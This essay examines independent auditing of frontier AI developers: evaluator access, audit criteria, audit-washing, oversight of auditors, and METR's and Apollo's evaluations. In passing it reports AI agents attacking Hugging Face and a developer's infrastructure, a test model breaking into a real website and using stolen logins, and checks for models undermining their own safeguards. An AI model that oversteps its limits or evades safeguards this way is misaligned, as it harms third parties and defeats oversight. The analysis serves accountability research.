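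Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

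These limits matter because they let the company influence which witnesses the auditor hears. An engineer who saw a monitoring alarm ignored might mention it to an evaluator over lunch, but not if the evaluator must first report the conversation to management. Slack messages are also valuable because people wrote them as events happened, without an auditor in mind, so they are harder to tidy up afterwards than a formal report.

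OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. This is a fair defence of a first attempt. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

How much the limits matter also depends on which claim the evaluator is checking. Transluce wants to know how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, and it can learn a lot from the tests and their transcripts. Apollo Research has a harder job because one of the four questions in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether models have tried to undermine their own safeguards while OpenAI was using them internally. To answer no with confidence, Apollo would have to know about all the places where OpenAI uses the models. If it found no attempts in a selection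 of records, there could still have been some elsewhere.

#### How access can grow

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an encouraging precedent. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back for two more days. After they noted in their second report that the evidence was still incomplete, they returned for another two days and received a fuller set of transcripts. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the agents.

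OpenAI still chose which dates the investigation covered, and it excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing a repeat. So the investigators could explain how the agents had behaved, but they couldn't assess whether OpenAI had responded well.

They also had more material than they could read. Each transcript was extremely long, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More data raises *q* only if the auditor has enough people and good enough tools to find the important parts.

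### Leaks, secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. A description of a weakness in the biological filters could help someone exploit it, and details of how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work. Each additional person with access is also someone a thief could bribe or trick.

Attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. If a developer sends its secrets to several small organisations, an attacker only has to break into the least secure one.

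Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the evidence on their own premises. METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops, and OpenAI provides Transluce with devices and a workspace. For especially sensitive facts, Brundage and colleagues suggest either showing them on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material the auditors may not see. The summary is a weaker option because the auditors have to trust the system that wrote it.

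A trade secret can often stay secret even after an auditor has seen it. A developer that wants to show its training didn't reward deception could let an auditor read the training records and publish only the conclusion, as Apollo Research proposes. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, but otherwise they would have to trust the developer, which has more to gain from a reassuring answer.

Auditors, like developers, have information to protect. A developer that sees the questions in a test could train its next model to answer them, and an auditor who runs the test on the developer's computers may reveal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this as a problem of protecting both sides at once. A developer can partly address it by promising not to store what the auditor sends, as OpenAI has done for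 some testers. Working on site protects the developer better than the auditor, so an embedded evaluator may want to keep some tests for use elsewhere. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards for remote evaluation, which have to protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data.

Tests run by outside firms can also be dangerous. OpenAI described a hacking exercise by the security firm Irregular in which the models were told they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and the fictional target shared its name with a real website. One model broke into the real site and used login details it found there. Moving such tests to the developer's offices isn't enough, because the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment. Whoever runs the test should have someone else confirm beforehand that the models have no internet access.

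The remaining objection is that access takes staff time and money. Developers' staff have to find documents, answer questions and remove secrets from reports, often just before a release. Computing is also expensive. METR's investigators used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models during their brief work on the Hugging Face attack. Such sums are small for a frontier developer, but evaluators who refuse payment and get no free access might be unable to afford them.

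Reviewing an experiment can be cheaper than repeating it. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if criminals retrained them, it asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results, because few of them had the equipment to do the retraining themselves. This kind of review can expose bad reasoning, but the reviewers have to take more on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a sensible general rule that access should be in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of assurance people want from it. A company that offers only limited access should then accept a lower assurance level.

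### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test public products without asking the developer have the lowest level of access, but the developer doesn't choose them or decide what they may investigate. For simple claims about a public product, this makes them a useful check on auditors who depend on the developer's goodwill.

A developer can discourage researchers from testing its models. Many companies' terms of use forbid customers to get around safeguards, which red-teamers try to do, and a company can close red-teamers' accounts. In the United States, researchers may also fear a lawsuit or prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks.

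Researchers who test AI systems have some legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the trustworthiness of generative AI from the rule against breaking digital locks.

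Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a solution the same year in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing weaknesses, and not to close those researchers' accounts. Both promises matter because a researcher without an account can't do the work even if nobody sues. But the promises are voluntary, and developers are less likely to make them if they have more to hide.

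Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to provide such protection, as long as researchers follow established good practice. They also want victims to have someone to hold responsible, and Irregular's accident shows why. A law could reasonably stop a developer from suing a tester who got past its filters, but the owner of the website that the model broke into had agreed to nothing and should still be able to claim for the damage.

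## What developers are measured against, and who checks the auditors

Even an auditor with full access to a developer needs a criterion, a statement of what the developer ought to have done. Suppose the auditor finds that a model's filters stop 99% of requests for help with a dangerous virus. The developer and a critic may disagree about whether that is excellent or alarming. The auditor can settle the matter only by comparing the figure with a rule, such as a promise to stop 99.9%.

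A precise criterion also helps the auditor know where to look. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of what AI auditing can learn from other kinds of auditing, gives the example of an advertising platform. An auditor could ask whether the platform breaks a particular ban in the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. A vague criterion lowers *q* in the formula from the incentive argument, because an auditor can't detect a departure from a standard that nobody has set.

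### Three kinds of criterion

The easiest criterion to apply is the company's own safety framework, because it already exists and the company can hardly call it unfair. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

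The disadvantage is that the company writes the standards it is audited against. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development, so an auditor couldn't show that they had broken a commitment. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all become less careful without breaking their own rules.

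These scores measure what companies had written by late 2025, not what they did, and a young industry will score badly by the standards of nuclear power. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject explains only part of the low scores.

A management-system standard depends less on the company's own wording. The best known for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization, covers how a company organises its work. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability*, a 2024 post from a trade association of software companies, describes such frameworks as helping companies put people and processes in place to manage risks, involve senior managers and set their own risk tolerance. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company manages its risks in an orderly way, but not that the risks are small.

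An outside rule about acceptable risk would set a limit that the company can't choose, like Gujarat's limit on factory dust. For frontier AI, the rule could limit the probability of a harm of a given severity, such as by keeping the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills thousands of people below 1 in 10,000. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws contain few substantive rules and generally require only that a company have some kind of safety policy.

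A hypothetical company shows why the choice of criterion matters. The company promises in its framework that its filters will stop 99% of attempts to get help with a virus, and an auditor confirms that they do. It also has an executive in charge of the risk, written assessments and a quarterly review, so it earns its management certificate. If 2,000 people try to misuse the model each year, the filters stop 1,980 of them and 20 get through. If each of those 20 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak, the chance of at least one that year is about 2%, or 200 times the limit. The company passes both audits because neither auditor has to ask how many people will try or what they could do with the help.

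I invented the numbers here. Nobody knows the real values, and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Under an outside rule, auditors have the right question to answer, but they can't yet answer it reliably.

 

Stelling and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which a company works backwards from the maximum risk to things an auditor can measure. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of virus knowledge, the filters must stop a certain share of attempts, and the company must explain why that share keeps the risk below the limit. The auditor can then check the measurements and criticise the explanation, much as METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey.

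An outside rule can also be too weak, especially if developers help to write it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress. Under the draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A serious risk that was not imminent would not qualify.

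### How an audit becomes a formality

When criteria are vague, two honest auditors can look at the same facts and disagree. This happens even with a written code. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A company that can choose its auditor will prefer the one with the more convenient interpretation.

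Letting auditors define their own scope is also a problem, because developers can claim the same verification after very different audits. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would license verification bodies to assess whichever risks they choose. One developer could hire a body that spends months trying to break its safeguards against cyberattacks, another could hire one that reads its privacy policy, and both could advertise that a licensed body had verified them.

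More detailed rules help up to a point. Raji and colleagues report that auditors in Belgium made fewer errors and became more independent after the country adopted more rule-based standards. But they also cite research in which very detailed standards led accountants to tick boxes instead of using their judgement. In AI, detailed rules also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to set the goals of an audit in general terms and let the methods change as models do.

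#### Audit-washing

A company engages in *audit-washing*, a term modelled on "greenwashing", when it uses a weak audit to look more trustworthy than it is. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* applies the term to audits that are inadequate or lack clear standards, and that give false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws.

The best-documented case in AI concerns HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. It commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and then marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA had reviewed the documentation of only one assessment and had not independently evaluated the company's data or models. HireVue controlled the scope, publicised the results itself, and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. An employer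 who saw only the publicity could easily have thought that an outsider had tested the whole product. The audit was poor evidence that the software was free of discrimination, though the case doesn't prove that anyone was discriminated against.

The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to obtain outside assessments. The German Marshall Fund cites Chris Hoofnagle's finding that Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against it several times in the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had violated wiretapping laws. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, so it can do well in one while breaking the law.

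### The board that inspects company auditors

The United States began inspecting the auditors of public companies after the Enron scandal. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company, while also earning consulting fees from it, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, to oversee these auditors.

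These firms must register with the board, which sets standards for their work, ethics and independence. Its inspectors review parts of the firms' audits, and the board can investigate and discipline auditors who break the rules. If a firm fixes a defect within 12 months, the board does not publish it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, supervises the board and approves its budget, which comes from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers.

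The board's inspections give auditors the same kind of incentive that audits give their clients. An auditor tempted to overlook a client's lapse has to consider that an inspector may later review the file.

Raji and colleagues cite two studies of whether this works. One found that auditors the board inspects did higher-quality audits than auditors it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom worked for foreign companies registered in the United States. The comparison is useful because both groups audited companies that report to the same US regulator. But the auditors were not randomly assigned to the groups, and countries that keep US inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits.

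The other study found that inspections improved quality by prompting worse auditors to leave the market. That is good for accounting, which has many firms, but it could be a problem for frontier AI. If an AI oversight board drove out two poor auditors, there might be few good ones to take over their work.

Checking auditors' work seems to be more useful than making it harder to enter the profession. Several studies found that changes to the licensing requirements for US accountants had no meaningful effect on the accountants' quality, and another found that stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' teeth on average. But a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made food safety inspectors more accurate and consistent. The Gujarat experiment also supports checking auditors' work, although its back-checks were only one of several changes introduced together.

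### Who would check AI auditors

Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board for AI, inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who violated them. It could also vet auditors before they received access to confidential systems, which would make it harder for companies to justify refusing them. Raji and colleagues want law firms, journalists and campaign groups to be able to qualify as auditors, not only academics, who may prefer questions that lead to interesting papers.

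The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for frontier AI would be closer to the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than the government does, to compete with a lucrative industry for staff. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, the formal recognition that they are competent and independent. To test an audit, it might give a second auditor the same access and compare their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting several governments appoint board members, and including many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that no single interest can control the body.

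The proposed accreditation would have tiers. Every applicant would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor.

Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, would similarly approve each verification body only for particular kinds of work. A body that is good at assessing AI tutors for schools may know nothing about cyberattacks. They also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories: slipping unidentified test cases into an evaluator's routine work. This would be easier with a batch of transcripts than with an audit of a whole company, since no one could fabricate an entire frontier developer as a test case.

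#### The first standards for evaluators

Some standards already exist, including AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum produced. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations, and Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also covers what readers need to know about an evaluation, such as who did it, its scope, and any limits on access or publication.

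If ORCAA's audit of HireVue had followed rules like these, customers could have seen how little it covered. But AEF-1 mainly governs the relationship between evaluators and developers and does not set a level of acceptable risk, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still have only the developer's own framework to measure against. AEF-1 partly avoids Manheim and colleagues' objection to industry-written standards because it comes from evaluators, not developers, though evaluators also have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

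Governments have started with technical methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers automated tests but not red-teaming or evaluations of AI agents, so it would be little help to an evaluator investigating something like the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

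### Whether the field is ready for compulsory audits

Many industry groups have told the US government that it is too early to make audits compulsory. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the Commerce Department agency NTIA, summarises their comments. TechNet, which represents technology companies, called a mandate premature. An association of human resources executives wrote that there were not yet mature, accepted standards for judging whether an AI system is fair. The Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves, and the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

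BSA makes the fullest version of this argument. It argues that financial audits work because accountants have agreed-upon standards, a strict regulator and a large profession, and that AI auditors have none of these. Without standards, audits can't produce reliable and repeatable results. Few outsiders understand complex AI systems, while a company's own staff already do. Audits also expose confidential data and burden small companies. BSA concludes that governments should not require audits until there are international standards to audit against, and that regulators can meanwhile ask companies for their internal assessments.

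BSA's members would have to pay for these audits, but its description of the field was largely accurate. BSA quotes NTIA, which favoured requiring independent evaluations for high-risk uses of AI, as admitting that internal evaluations were "more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations".

Cost is a much weaker objection to audits for frontier developers than for small companies. A bill of several hundred thousand dollars could ruin a start-up, but it is tiny compared with what Anthropic plans to spend on its arrangement with Accenture. NTIA also suggests ways to cut costs, such as letting auditors ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data.

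#### What has changed since 2024

Lawmakers are acting before the standards are ready. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. In September California created a process for recognising verification bodies that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, though it does not require developers to use them. Another new California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems, was a draft when BSA was writing and has since been published.

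But Kalkar and colleagues found in November 2026 that there were still no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections. So the industry groups are still mostly right about the state of the field, at least for audits of catastrophic risk.

Governments don't necessarily have to wait for a mature auditing profession before requiring AI audits. The German Marshall Fund recounts that England first required financial audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no uniform standards, established training or professional status. In the United States, audits became routine only after Congress required them in the 1930s, following the stock market crash. Compulsory audits gave people a reason to develop the kind of profession that BSA wants in place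 before AI audits are required.

The history of financial auditing is not entirely reassuring, because the profession took decades to develop and still did not prevent the Enron fraud. An early audit of a frontier developer could give people false confidence about a much greater danger. A sensible compromise is to require audits now of what auditors can already check, such as whether a company kept its specific promises and whether its filters cover all its traffic. Kalkar and colleagues would add requirements as methods improve and have auditors disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question.

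#### Too few auditors

In 2022 Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, estimated that there were only 10 to 20 reputable firms auditing algorithms. The pool of qualified evaluators is still small, and Kalkar and colleagues report that it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers. Many experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar these shareholders from leading those audits but let them help if they disclose their holdings.

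The shortage of auditors is less daunting if only a few frontier developers need audits. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months. Auditing six developers twice a year on that scale would occupy 24 people full time. Audits of whole companies would need several times as many people, but a large accounting firm could supply some of them, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do some of the audits. Auditing every company that uses AI to hire staff or approve loans would be a far bigger task.

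Expanding mandatory audits faster than the supply of auditors would encourage auditors to be less thorough. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, since they have much less money than the developers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give auditors the same kind of conditional legal protection they want for independent researchers.

#### The gap in the White House accord

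The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors before most of these questions are answered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring her firm more business. Her criticism of the accord is still sound, and she accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She points to a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

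Under the accord, auditors assess whether a developer's internal controls work, but the developer designs those controls. The hypothetical company with a 2% yearly chance of causing an outbreak could pass because its filters work as designed. Better-qualified auditors would not fix this problem, which comes from the accord's choice of criterion.

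## Who is told the findings, and what that does to frankness

A developer has more to lose from a bad audit if the auditor publishes it, so publication strengthens the incentive to avoid lapses. But it also gives the developer's staff a reason to tell the auditor less. Patients tell a doctor things they would keep from an insurance inspector, and an auditor meant to provide both pressure and feedback has to act partly as each.

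### An engineer who knows about a flaw

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer discovers that the system for monitoring the company's AI agents has not covered one group of servers for six weeks. It was an honest mistake, only the engineer and a manager know about it, and an auditor arrives on Monday.

If only the company will see the findings, an engineer has little to lose by telling the auditor about a gap. The auditor may have seen a similar one elsewhere and know how to close it. But no customer or regulator will hear about it, so the company has hardly any more reason than before to prevent the next one.

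If the auditor will publish the findings, a manager may ask an engineer who knows of a gap to say nothing until it is closed. Lawyers may advise staff to answer only the questions they are asked. Even if nobody lies, the auditor then has to find the gap without help.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the auditor has a 20% chance of finding the gap without help and is certain to learn of it if the engineer speaks up. The engineer speaks up 80% of the time in a confidential audit and 10% of the time in a public one. The auditor learns of 84% of such gaps in a confidential audit (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) but only 28% in a public one (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). In the formula from the incentive argument, publication cuts *q*, the chance that the auditor sees a lapse, by two-thirds.

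Publishing the findings also raises *L*, the developer's loss when a lapse is found. If a finding costs the company $2 million when private and $50 million when public, the expected cost of a lapse is about $1.7 million under the confidential audit and $14 million under the public one. These figures assume that the audit is certain to happen and that the auditor reports everything. A developer tempted to drop an $8 million safeguard would do so only under the confidential audit. But that audit would uncover three times as many honest mistakes as the public one.

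Publicity can make some people more willing to talk. An engineer whose manager has ignored a warning for months may see a confidential audit as another way to bury it, and may talk only to an auditor who can publish. Publicity and frankness conflict most over flaws that are embarrassing but that the company intends to fix anyway.

### Pressure on the company's own judgement

The consequences of a finding can also affect what a company concludes before any auditor arrives. In a February 2026 essay, Holden Karnofsky explains why he felt so much pressure to find that Anthropic's models were below the danger thresholds in its old safety framework. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have implied a pause and could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He saw little benefit to the public in pausing, because he expected competitors to carry on.

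The pressure would have mattered less if the evidence had been clear. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a "grey zone" and expects to be in it for a long time. A company in the grey zone can defend calling the risk high or low, so it can easily drift towards the more convenient answer without anybody being dishonest.

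The new framework drops the implied pause. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky expects these reports to be easier to write honestly when a bad answer does not trigger an unreasonable penalty.

The report of August 2026 was an early test of frankness. The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed both an unreleased internal model and the long gap in its biological filters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

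This is roughly what Karnofsky would have predicted, but it is only one report, and Anthropic also had more to disclose because its models had become more capable. Karnofsky led the policy change and has a stake in its success. His argument also leaves a problem, because a company that faces no penalty for reporting a high risk can report it frankly and do nothing about it. He himself credits the old framework with getting the filters built.

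An outside auditor has no product to launch, so it might judge more calmly whether a threshold has been crossed. But if the auditor's answer could halt the company's work, and the company can dismiss the auditor, some of the pressure will shift to the auditor.

### Confession without punishment in aviation

Aviation has the best-known solution to this conflict. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

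The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead. NASA cannot punish pilots, and its staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else.

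This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The example of the engineer shows why the last exception is essential. Suppose the auditor keeps honest mistakes private if the developer's staff volunteer them, and publishes everything else. The table applies the earlier numbers to all three arrangements.

| | Confidential audit | Public audit | Public audit that protects volunteered mistakes |
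|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes the auditor learns of | 84% | 28% | 84% |
| Expected cost of deliberately dropping a safeguard | $1.7 million | $14 million | $14 million |
| Developer's choice about an $8 million safeguard | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The mixed arrangement looks best on both counts, but only because the auditor in this example can always tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. A developer that could pass off the missing safeguard as an oversight would report it voluntarily, pay $2 million and save $8 million.

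Aviation also has advantages that AI developers lack. Thousands of pilots could have written any given report, so removing a name protects its author well. There are only a few frontier developers, so a description of a monitoring system might identify the company, or even the engineer, without naming either. Pilots also have a personal reason to want the system to work, since they are on the plane. And the FAA's protection is for individuals, so a pilot's report doesn't spare an airline a fine for neglecting maintenance.

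NASA's confidential aviation reports cannot show how common a danger is, because they come only from people who chose to write. For serious accidents, the United States relies on a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel people to hand over evidence and publishes its conclusions. Confidential reporting in aviation therefore supplements public investigation.

### Four companies and one public report

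METR tried to combine private feedback with a public conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies after studying the company's internal models and how it used them. METR also wrote one public report covering all four, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments but stressed that the companies had "no editorial control".

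This gave METR more freedom than earlier agreements had, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. METR was also unusually open about the weaknesses of the arrangement, which it said was not designed to provide robust accountability.

The companies could leave silently at any time before they approved any of their non-public information for the public report. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. Even a company that stayed had some leverage, because METR had already done weeks of work and wanted all four to remain. In the formula, the right to leave lowers *a*, the chance of an audit, for the companies that expect to do badly.

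Companies could also withhold non-public details or have METR make them anonymous. METR mentioned such cuts only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

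METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weakly supported criticism is often good practice. But a customer or investor who wants to reward the safest developer needs the comparisons that METR avoided. METR may have had to weaken that incentive to get four competitors to show it their internal models. That was reasonable for a pilot, because nobody could compel the developers to give METR access.

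### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large project examined a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

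METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing research work. If each model helps build the next one sooner, outsiders have less time to find a problem in the model they are studying before a more capable one replaces it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. AP (2026) reported the finding with less of this caution, summarising it as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

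The public part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. However, METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic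 had been increasing its training compute faster than before.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Those staff gave METR answers varied enough to suggest that they were speaking fairly freely. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since someone who writes code 12 times faster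 may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

The interviews were especially important because METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records and from what people told it.

#### Two versions of a risk report

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

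According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

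The company could honestly write in public that it had not reached two, since its best estimate was 1.97 and it suspected the true figure was lower. But a reader would reasonably have imagined a lower figure and less doubt about it. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference without seeing both versions, so this is good evidence that a private reader can make a public document more accurate.

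The distinction also mattered for Anthropic's safety framework. In its review of this part of the risk report, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already passed an early-warning threshold, though they were still low in risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy as implying that the models had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

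Karnofsky's account of the old thresholds suggests one possible reason why Anthropic chose the shorter wording. A company close to a threshold has a motive to describe itself as below it, even when crossing it no longer implies a pause. The two versions are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

Readers of the public report waited almost 12 weeks for METR's correction. If Anthropic really was working at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five and a half months.

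#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

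The acceleration may level off if a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, soon holds back Anthropic's research. Otherwise it may continue. METR could tell readers that there were no clear signs of a limit, but readers could not examine the analysis behind that judgement.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could speed up other AI developers. According to an AP report that Brinsa cites, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them for the same reason and because the details had commercial value.

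This argument is better than the usual appeal to trade secrecy, because someone worried about a race has a real reason not to publish information that could speed it up. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell the difference. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

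METR's right to describe the redactions gives readers some protection, because they know that the published test scores are not METR's whole case and know roughly what is missing. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them "if this is what it takes to get the report".

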